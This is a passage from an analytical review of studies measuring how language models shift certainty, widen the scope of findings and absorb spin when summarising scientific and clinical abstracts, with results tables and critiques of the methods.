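The experiment most relevant to abstract-only answers used 500 complete abstracts. Belem and colleagues took 100 journal abstracts from each of five fields in the social and life sciences, all published in 2020, before researchers could write with ChatGPT. One prompt asked the models to rephrase the abstract at about the same length, and the other asked for its main finding in one sentence, as for a literature review. The judge then had to identify the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version, and compare how certain each claim was in the two texts.

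| Model | Claims distorted | Claims made surer | Rises per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0% | 11.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 21.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8% | 22.7% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 15.8% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% | 12.3% | 3.6 |

The models distorted a smaller share of claims than of single sentences, but the changes were far more one-sided. Even GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single findings, raised it more than three times as often as they lowered it.

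If the judge is right, every model lowered the certainty of fewer than 4% of the claims that made it into its rewrite, so the third premise holds for at least 96% of them.

The most lopsided result also has the weakest validation. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings of whole documents with people's. For X-ray reports, Belem and colleagues built 160 pairs of texts in which they knew which was more certain, but they used them to improve the prompt, so the pairs can't also serve as an independent test. They had no such set for abstracts. They call the document results initial evidence, which seems right.

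The measure may also miss some inflation. If a summary leaves out a claim, the judge has nothing to compare and gives no score, so dropping a caveat altogether doesn't count as distortion.

Editing with language models could explain part of the decline in hedging that Jang and colleagues found in machine-learning abstracts. If models remove hedges about as often as they raised the certainty of the most hedged findings in the single-sentence results, their edits would account for roughly half to three quarters of the decline, given the estimated share of abstracts edited with them.

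### Clinical notes and student essays

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested the same thing in clinical text without using a model as the judge. They listed 91 expressions that doctors use to say how sure they are, and sorted them into five levels, from "no" and "without" through "likely" and "possible" to "rule out". Software searched 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports and found 9,184 places where one of these expressions applied to a medical finding, as in "possible pneumonia". Three models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

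When a rewrite kept the finding, the models preserved its level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases. In 38% to 45%, they dropped the wording that marked how certain the finding was and stated it as definite. They made the finding more hedged in 1% to 2% of cases.

The share of definite statements is probably too high. About a third of the source expressions are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which aren't uncertain. A rewrite could also replace "possible" with a hedge that isn't on the list, such as "we can't be sure", which the software might not count as a hedge. Partial shifts are more reliable evidence because the software found a listed expression in the rewrite, and only its level had changed. Among these, shifts toward certainty were still two to three times as common as shifts away from it.

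Belem and colleagues got a much lower figure from similar material. When their models rewrote whole sets of X-ray findings, the judge reported a change in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Part of the gap arises because most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions that express little uncertainty, while Du and colleagues counted only phrases that contained one of their expressions. The two studies' results agree more closely on the direction of the error than on how common it is.

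*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at changes of meaning. It uses embeddings to compare students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with three models' revisions of the same essays. The models moved the essays further from the first drafts than the students did, and all in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. In one of these grammar edits, a Claude Haiku model dropped "perhaps" from "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". However, in the main comparisons the models also received an expert's comments on the essay's content, which may have led them to change more than the grammar.

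Another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues suggests that models don't always make writing bolder, though the researchers didn't measure certainty. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without one. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

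Light editing may do less harm. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished the grammar and flow of claims after being told to preserve the meaning. Human annotators each found few changes of meaning, though they didn't agree on which claims had changed.

### Repeated rewriting and larger models

A finding often goes through more than one rewrite. An author may polish the abstract with a model, a research assistant may condense it into notes, and a chatbot may summarise the notes. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

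Nearly all the change in the certainty of scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain with further rewrites. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had lowered barely changed. In one chain of rewrites, tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) went from "could be" there to "may be present" to "are present". The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings, so there were more to remove, but the researchers don't claim that this explains the difference.

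They also repeated the test on scientific findings with greedy decoding, which makes the model always take the most probable next token instead of picking at random from several likely ones. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. This suggests that random choice doesn't explain the distortion, and that a model's most probable wording tends to express more certainty than the source.

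Larger models did not solve the problem, but the direction of their errors varied considerably. The table shows the results for the news task.

| Model | Distorted | Made surer | Made less sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
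| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that distortion persists at every size, which is true. But inflation fell steadily from the smallest Claude model to the largest, and the full GPT-5.4 made findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain. The judge comes from the same family as GPT-5.4, so its verdict on that model deserves some suspicion. The older scoring program did agree, though, that GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it. A general claim that models inflate the findings they rewrite is therefore too strong, at least for single sentences. (On X-ray paraphrases, seven of the eight models tilted upward, GPT-5.4 among them.)

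The researchers ran only the smallest model from each of these three families on the 500 abstracts, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.4 would be as cautious with an abstract as it was with a sentence. Developers have since replaced all these models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the newer ones.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce distortion by adding three instructions one after another: preserve the semantics, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

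With the first two instructions, the models raised and lowered certainty less often, but they still raised it more often than they lowered it. With the third, they did both about equally often. That helps someone who reads hundreds of summaries and cares only about the average, but a single summary still has about a 40% chance of conveying the wrong certainty, and its reader can't tell in which direction. Some of the remaining distortion will be noise from the judge. The paraphrasing prompt also still told the models to avoid the source's phrases, which made the new instruction harder to follow.

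Du and colleagues found a similar result with clinical text. When they told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the best score for preserving the original level of certainty rose to 62.5%, in summaries for clinicians. Scores for patient rewrites improved less and stayed below 48%.

An alternative is to change how the source states its certainty. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied the notes that AI agents store for later use and compress to save space. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, once with the uncertainty in brackets, as in "(unconfirmed)", and once with it in a separate labelled field. Two Claude models then compressed the notes under very tight limits, such as eight notes in 25 words.

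Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of cases with the labelled field and 14.4% with the bracketed remark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Kwon is a single independent researcher, and few tools compress their notes so severely. But the labelled field is easy to try in an assistant that takes notes on papers, since it only needs a separate line for how sure the authors were.

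### How human writers compare

People also change the certainty of findings when they retell them. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), researchers who compared press releases with the underlying papers found exaggerated claims in a third of the releases and exaggerated advice in 40%.

Belem and colleagues could compare models with human writers more closely, because each of their 397 findings came with a sentence about it from a real news story. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human versions and in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions.

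The journalists and the models had different tasks, so this comparison does not show that journalists are two or three times as faithful. The journalists were writing whole articles, probably with access to the full paper and sometimes to its authors, and nobody had asked them to rewrite a particular sentence. They could quote the original closely or put a caveat in the next sentence. A fair test would have people and models rewrite the same findings under the same instructions. The comparison still makes it harder to argue that the models are only reproducing what the average science journalist does.

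### Why models might raise certainty

Belem and colleagues discuss three possible causes of the distortion. The first is how far the model already agrees with the claim. A model might state a finding more firmly than the source does if it agrees with it, or add a hedge if it doesn't. To test this, the researchers asked the models how far they agreed with each scientific finding and compared the answers with the shifts in certainty in the rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, so prior agreement doesn't seem to explain the distortion.

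A model's beliefs do affect its summaries when the source flatly contradicts them. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of short documents. Each pair differed only in its central claim, and was written so that the model would agree with one version and reject the other. Every model was less faithful to the version it rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some models weakened "confirmed" to "claims", some refused, and some reported the opposite of what the document said. The models were nearly always faithful on questions where they had no settled view, such as disputed moral or political ones.

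The two results are compatible. Zahraei and colleagues used false or socially sensitive claims, and a typical research finding is neither. A language model will rarely have a strong prior about whether a strong social media presence helps fashion models find work, which is one of the findings in the set. Disbelief also mostly leads a model to weaken, reverse or refuse to report a claim, so it can't explain why models strengthen ordinary findings.

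The second possible cause is that models have read a great deal of science journalism, which often drops hedges, and may drop them too when given a similar task. This explanation fits the high rates in the news task and phrases like "Scientists have discovered". It fits the 500 abstracts less well, because the prompts there asked for an academic tone and academic writing is full of hedges. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

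The third is post-training, in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They often have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the assistant to score well with it. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the assistant learns to avoid hedging.

There is some evidence that reward models prefer plain statements to hedged ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models trained with reward models used more boosters than hedges when they answered questions, while models without that training used more hedges. The reward model it examined gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with boosters 0.82. A preference for plain statements would favor changing *may be* to *is*, which removes a hedge without adding a booster. *Reward Bias Substitution*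 (2026) also argues that reward models give correct answers lower scores for hedging, but it cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it.

Post-training can also make a model less faithful to its source. Zahraei and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training. For the open model Tülu 3 8B, the gap in faithfulness between claims it accepted and claims it rejected grew from 6.3 to 26.1 points after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The main change was that the model reported the opposite of the source more often, so this is evidence about faithfulness in general, not about lost hedges.

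The same method can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, using preferences from a model judge. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one test and from 11% to 55% on another. The effect of preference training on hedging therefore seems to depend on which answers the judge prefers. Belem and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so they can't say how much post-training contributed to the shifts they found.

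## Whether models widen the scope of findings

A model can also broaden a finding without expressing more certainty about it. In one study, patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis received either aspirin or enoxaparin, another drug that prevents blood clots. The abstract reported that more of the aspirin patients had clots within 90 days. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote in its summary that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" after such operations. The abstract lacked the hedge "suggests", so a judge looking only at certainty might rate the summary as more cautious. But the summary omits the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period, and changes a past-tense result about one group of patients into a general statement about two drugs.

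*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on model judges, calls it a change of scope when a claim expands to cover more people, places or times but the writer's commitment to it stays the same. In a change of strength, only the commitment changes. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, the paper treats deleting the conditions under which an effect appeared as a change of strength, although the deletion also makes the claim cover more cases.

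A broad claim needs more evidence than a narrow one, so scope matters for calibration. The word "suggests" may be about right when a claim covers only patients like those in the study, but too strong when the claim is extended to everyone else.

### Three ways to widen a claim

The enoxaparin summary comes from the main experiment on this problem, which Peters and Chin-Yee published in April 2025 as *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. To measure overgeneralisation, they compare each summary with the text it summarises and count three kinds of change. The term usually means something different, which is stating a finding for a wider population or range of conditions than the study covered. An invented trial sentence shows all three changes.

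| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Source | The results suggest that 64% of the 180 patients on the drug had less pain. |
| Generic claim | The results suggest that patients on the drug have less pain. |
| Present tense | The results suggest that 64% of patients on the drug have less pain. |
| Recommendation | The results suggest that doctors should prescribe the drug for pain. |

A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a word or figure such as "some", "many" or "64%" before its subject. A generic claim that patients have less pain doesn't specify how many do, so a reader can take it to mean some, most or all of them. The present-tense version that keeps the percentage applies it to patients in general instead of the 180 in the trial. A recommendation also depends on side effects, costs and alternatives, which the trial may not have examined. All four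 sentences contain the same hedge.

If a text's conclusions include any of these three forms, Peters and Chin-Yee call it generalised, and otherwise restricted.

### The experiment

They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The six newer ones, which they tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

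Peters and Chin-Yee used 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 summaries of full articles. They took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and 100 from *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. The 100 full articles came from the same medical journals.

They used three prompts for the abstracts. In the simple prompt they only asked for a summary, in the systematic prompt they told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and in the accuracy prompt they told it not to introduce inaccuracies. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It was 0, the least random setting, for 400 summaries, and for the rest it was 0.7 or whatever the chatbot's website used.

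Two people coded every text as generalised or restricted. A third coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. People agree far less on how certain a sentence sounds, probably because judging tone is harder than spotting a verb's tense.

### Results for abstracts

The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions in each model's summary. In the originals, the number was 20.

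| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are increases over the 20 abstracts that already made general claims. DeepSeek had the lowest increase, with the simple prompt (46 minus 20), and LLaMA 3.3 had the highest, with the accuracy prompt (93 minus 20). The 73% figure understates how consistently LLaMA widened findings, because only 80 of the abstracts were restricted to begin with and it widened 73 of them.

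Models rarely narrowed the scope of findings. The newer ones turned a generalised abstract into a restricted summary in at most 7% of cases. Claude 2 was the only model that narrowed conclusions slightly more often than it widened them.

Claude models did best overall, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them because none of the three differed significantly from the original abstracts. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't either. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries, twice as many as the originals, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. The paper lists ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) among the six models that overgeneralise and Claude 3.7 (p = 0.064) among those that don't, using a threshold of 0.05. By the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this analysis, neither result is significant, and only five models count as overgeneralising. It would be safer to say that Claude 2 and Claude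 3.5 did well and Claude 3.7 was middling.

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple prompt, the only exception within a family was ChatGPT-4.5, which did better than ChatGPT-4o. Among the Claude models, the count rose from 19 to 31 to 40, so the family's good record may not hold for later models.

On the 100 science abstracts, by contrast, the four older models hardly widened the findings on balance, though the paper gives this little attention. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals for all 200 shows that 88 of the science abstracts were already generalised. With the simple prompt, the models each produced between 83 and 91 generalised conclusions when summarising them. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical abstracts, where journals prefer the past tense, so the high rates may not apply to fields with a different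 style.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more when they always chose the most probable word, as they do at temperature 0. Although the two experiments used different models, they show that a low temperature does not always reduce exaggeration.

### Results for full articles

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models' summaries with those of human experts, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had also summarized each article. They tested GPT-4 Turbo (both through its programming interface and as ChatGPT-4), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

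The human summaries were about as restricted as the articles. The models' summaries were much more likely to be generalised, with an odds ratio of 6.72 against the articles and 4.85 against the human summaries.

An odds ratio of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 20% of the human summaries were generalised, the odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which means 55% of the model summaries would be generalised. That is a little under three times the human rate, rather than nearly five times.

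The models in the combined figure also differed widely. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include any Claude models. Specialists wrote the human summaries for other doctors, so press officers or journalists might not have done as well.

These models had the whole article, including its description of the patients and its limitations, and they still widened the conclusions. The lower odds ratio for abstracts, 2.0, does not show that full text makes the problem worse, because that figure includes the Claude models and the science abstracts that were already generalised, and the full articles were different papers.

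### Why asking for accuracy might backfire

Models overgeneralised more with the accuracy prompt than with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90). Every model that received both prompts did worse with the accuracy prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved from 31 generalised summaries to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee conjecture that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies might make them more likely. They base this on ironic rebound, the finding that people who try not to think of something may think of it more. They say that nobody has tested the conjecture.

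Some later work has tested models for ironic rebound, but with single words. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a particular word and measured how probable the word then became. They found rebound soon after the instruction in most of the models, but little or none in GPT-OSS-20B. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity and did not consistently find the strong form of the effect. A forbidden word left a trace in that activity, but a weaker one than a word the prompt had simply mentioned.

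Even if rebound is real, it does not explain these summaries well. The models did not go on to repeat the word "inaccuracies", and it is unclear why that word would prompt them to use the present tense. The systematic prompt forbids nothing, yet it raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 68 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 75. For those two models, some of the harm seems to come from adding any extra instruction, whatever it says.

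A simpler possibility is that the accuracy prompt was too vague to help. A model can get every number right and still write that a treatment "is effective", and nothing in the prompt marks this as inaccurate. That would explain why the prompt failed to reduce overgeneralisation, but not why it increased. More specific instructions have had different effects. Asking for the source's degree of certainty reduced certainty distortion in experiments by Belem and colleagues. In *CalBrief* (2026), a small test of research briefings with 96 takeaways, an explicit policy on matching claims to the evidence made models too conservative. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest instructing models to report findings in the past tense, but didn't test this.

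### Is the abstract the right standard?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the wider claims were true or well supported. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study therefore treats the abstract's wording as the correct scope and any departure from it as an error. Abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious in their wording. Readers expect a summary to tell them what a finding means, and researchers generalise more freely in their own discussion sections. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the text, but not that they mislead anyone.

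Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are warranted and useful, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. That is a fair standard for faithfulness but not for calibration. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, conflates the two when it describes the 73% as "inaccurate conclusions", though the study did not measure whether the conclusions were accurate.

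The source text can also be too broad. In an article for Stuff (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee say they had earlier reviewed more than 500 studies from top medical journals and found that over half generalised beyond the populations studied. A model that copied those claims exactly would still overgeneralise from the evidence, even though it had not widened the claims.

Grawitch's objection is strongest when applied to the change of tense, which affects the results more than the three categories suggest. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so a summary written entirely in the past tense will nearly always count as restricted. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee don't give this breakdown for the newer models.

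Some of the changes look harmless, but the coding scheme gives them the same weight as more serious ones. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 changed a finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats to a claim that it "does not significantly increase" them. In a more serious case, an abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

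Evidence also suggests that tense has little effect on how general readers think a finding is. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, asked people to rate health headlines and found no difference in perceived generalisability between generic and past-tense versions. Adding "some", as in "exercise helps some teens", made a headline seem slightly less general.

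### How people and models read generic claims

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, to rate 18 real research conclusions. Each conclusion had three versions: generic ("statins reduce the risk..."), past tense and hedged. Each participant saw one version and rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how much impact it would have on them. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

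Across all groups, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generic ones for how widely they applied, so tense affects how broadly readers interpret a finding. The size of the effect depends on the reader. A rough calculation from the published coefficients and group sizes puts the drop at about 0.25 points for laypeople, 0.5 for biomedical researchers, 0.7 for psychologists and close to zero for the two models.

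This reply is weaker than it looks, because the lay readers a chatbot's summary is most likely to mislead already interpret past-tense findings broadly. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the past tense may protect these readers less than people assume. The change of tense affects experts more, and they are also the best placed to check the paper.

ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek both rated generic claims as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower than laypeople. The models also rated the claims as much more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points. If a model treats "was effective" and "is effective" as nearly interchangeable, it may not keep the wording the paper used.

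The participants were also asked to choose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the humans, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, explaining in one answer that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the humans'.

These tasks didn't involve writing summaries, and DeepSeek had the higher scores for scope but chose the more cautious phrase. Some of the high ratings may also be justified. Many studies support the benefit of statins, and a model may have read much of that research, while a layperson has only the sentence to go on. Peters and colleagues didn't separate how broad a claim sounded from how much participants believed it, so their results can't show how much of the difference is overconfidence.

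### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment on current models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of overgeneralisation did not reliably appear. Grawitch tested only that one article and describes the result as an anecdote.

Other work from 2026 suggests the tendency hasn't gone away. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (2026) found that texts by models were more generic than texts by people. In an evaluation of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes research papers, people audited five finished papers. The numbers were almost always right, and the remaining error was a claim about a wider range of methods or settings than the study had tested.

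In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen more recent models on a related task, in which they answered 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and had to back each claim with an exact quote. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotes for 98% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little, since a search of the same guideline sections for better quotes raised the figure to 85.1%. The remaining 15% or so is a rough upper limit on how often the model went beyond the guidelines, in scope or in any other way. For GPT-5.4, the limit was about 7%. These rates are much lower than those of the worst models in 2025, but guidelines are already written as general advice, so a model has less to widen than when it summarises a single trial.

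The 2025 figures therefore describe ten particular models, most of them summarising abstracts from four medical journals. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers generalise from the models tested to AI as a whole, and readers could easily do the same with these results. Peters and Chin-Yee have published their texts, summaries and coding criteria, so the main work in repeating the test on current models would be coding the answers.

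## Whether models discount oversold and weak evidence

The fourth premise is that models, unlike experienced readers, don't correct for an abstract's shortcomings. If the conclusion is favorable to a drug but the results show no significant difference on the primary outcome, a careful reader relies on the results.

### One trial in two versions

Sometimes the abstract contains everything a reader needs to make this correction. Yun and colleagues give an example from a trial comparing treatment A with comparator B in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, so the cancer progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A.

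The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.74 to 1.14. Treatment A's true effect might therefore be anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one, including no difference (a ratio of 1). The p-value was 0.43, which means if the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 43% of the time.

The trial's investigators nevertheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B, with the results slightly in its favour. The trial found no significant difference in effectiveness, but A could still be somewhat worse. The evidence that the results favoured A is also thin. Tumours responded in 17.5% of patients in both groups. When tumours that stayed stable for 24 weeks were also counted, the rates were 42.2% with A and 36.1% with B, but the confidence interval for the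 difference included zero. Only the duration of responses, a secondary outcome, was significantly better with A.

A neutral version of the abstract has the same hazard ratio and interval, but concludes that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B". Someone who judged the treatment by its primary outcome would rate it about the same after reading either version.

### How far spin moves a model's rating

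Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 such pairs, all from cancer trials that had missed their primary outcomes. The pairs came from a 2014 experiment by Boutron and colleagues, who had edited out the spin and kept each edited abstract within 25 words of the original's length. They had also replaced the names of the treatments with labels, so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew about a drug.

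The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians and cancer researchers in the 2014 experiment. All 22 models were more susceptible than these experts. The experts also rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous and less important, so some of them may have noticed the problem and still thought better of the treatment.

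Part of the 3.38 difference may be reasonable, because the two versions don't report exactly the same data. The neutral breast-cancer abstract leaves out the 42.2% and 36.1% figures and adds the death rates, which were slightly higher with treatment A. But the experts read the same pairs, so this doesn't explain why the models' judgments shifted almost five times as much as the experts' did. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The newest, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and later models may handle spin better.

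Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in language a fifth-grader could understand. Three of the models rated the treatments from these summaries alone and again gave higher ratings when the source had contained spin. The differences were 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, similar to those for the original abstracts. No people rated the summaries, so it's unclear how much they would mislead a lay reader. Yun and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models had added to the spin or only passed it on.

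### Recognising spin without discounting it

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't recognise spin. When Yun and colleagues asked whether each abstract contained any, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

Other researchers have got better results from single models. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types, then had it judge 60 abstracts from the same 2014 experiment four times each. It was right in 230 of 240 judgements, and all 10 errors were neutral abstracts that it judged to contain spin. The longer prompt may have helped. The abstracts had also been public for a decade,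 so they could have been in the model's training text.

Models also do well when the question is narrower. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The best model, o1, was right for 92% of trials when given only the abstract's conclusion and 97% when given the title and whole abstract.

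For ten trials, o1 inferred success from the conclusion alone but correctly classed the trial as a failure when given the full abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusion didn't mention the primary outcome. In two others, the conclusion named the better treatment without spin, but o1 assumed it was the experimental one when it was the control. Koechli and colleagues sampled trials from leading journals without selecting for spin, so most of the abstracts were probably easier than those in the 2014 set. Still, o1 could clearly use the results section to overrule a misleading conclusion when the question directed it there.

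Models that can recognise spin don't necessarily discount it. Six of the 22 models detected spin with more than 80% accuracy, but these six, too, were generally more swayed by it than the experts when they rated the treatments. The rating question did not mention spin or the primary outcome.

### Prompts that make models more sceptical

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two abilities. One prompt gave the model the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin, another gave it the model's own earlier judgement, and a third asked it to judge spin and rate the treatment in the same reply. All three prompts explained what spin was and told the model to be more sceptical of spun abstracts. The table gives the average difference in the benefit rating between spun and neutral versions.

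| Prompt | Cancer trials (30 pairs) | Other specialties (150 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating question only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the model's own earlier verdict | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect spin, then rate | 1.14 | some reduction |

The last prompt worked best on the cancer trials and brought the models fairly close to the experts' 0.71. This is a little odd, since the models did better when they worked out the label themselves than when they were given the right one. Some models may have answered "yes" for nearly every abstract and then rated all the treatments lower, which would shrink the difference between the two versions even if the models couldn't tell them apart.

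Correct labels did little to help GPT-4o Mini discount spin when it rated one trial. The trial added a new test to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, to find precancerous changes. The combination found them in 21.8% of women and colposcopy alone in 19.9%, a difference that was not significant. The spun abstract emphasised a subgroup of women with mildly abnormal smear results, for whom the new test did help. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the neutral one. With the correct labels it gave 6 and 2, so the difference was still four points. When it had to look for spin first, it gave 4 and 2.

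The second column of the table comes from a larger and less carefully prepared set. Yun and colleagues took 150 abstracts with known spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. Average detection accuracy fell to 60%. Spin had a smaller effect on the ratings, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of it than human editors had. The models' own verdicts no longer helped, and asking for detection first helped less than it had with the cancer trials. No experts rated this set, so there is no human figure to compare with the 1.99. Asking a model to check for spin before it answers is an easy precaution, but these results don't justify relying on it.

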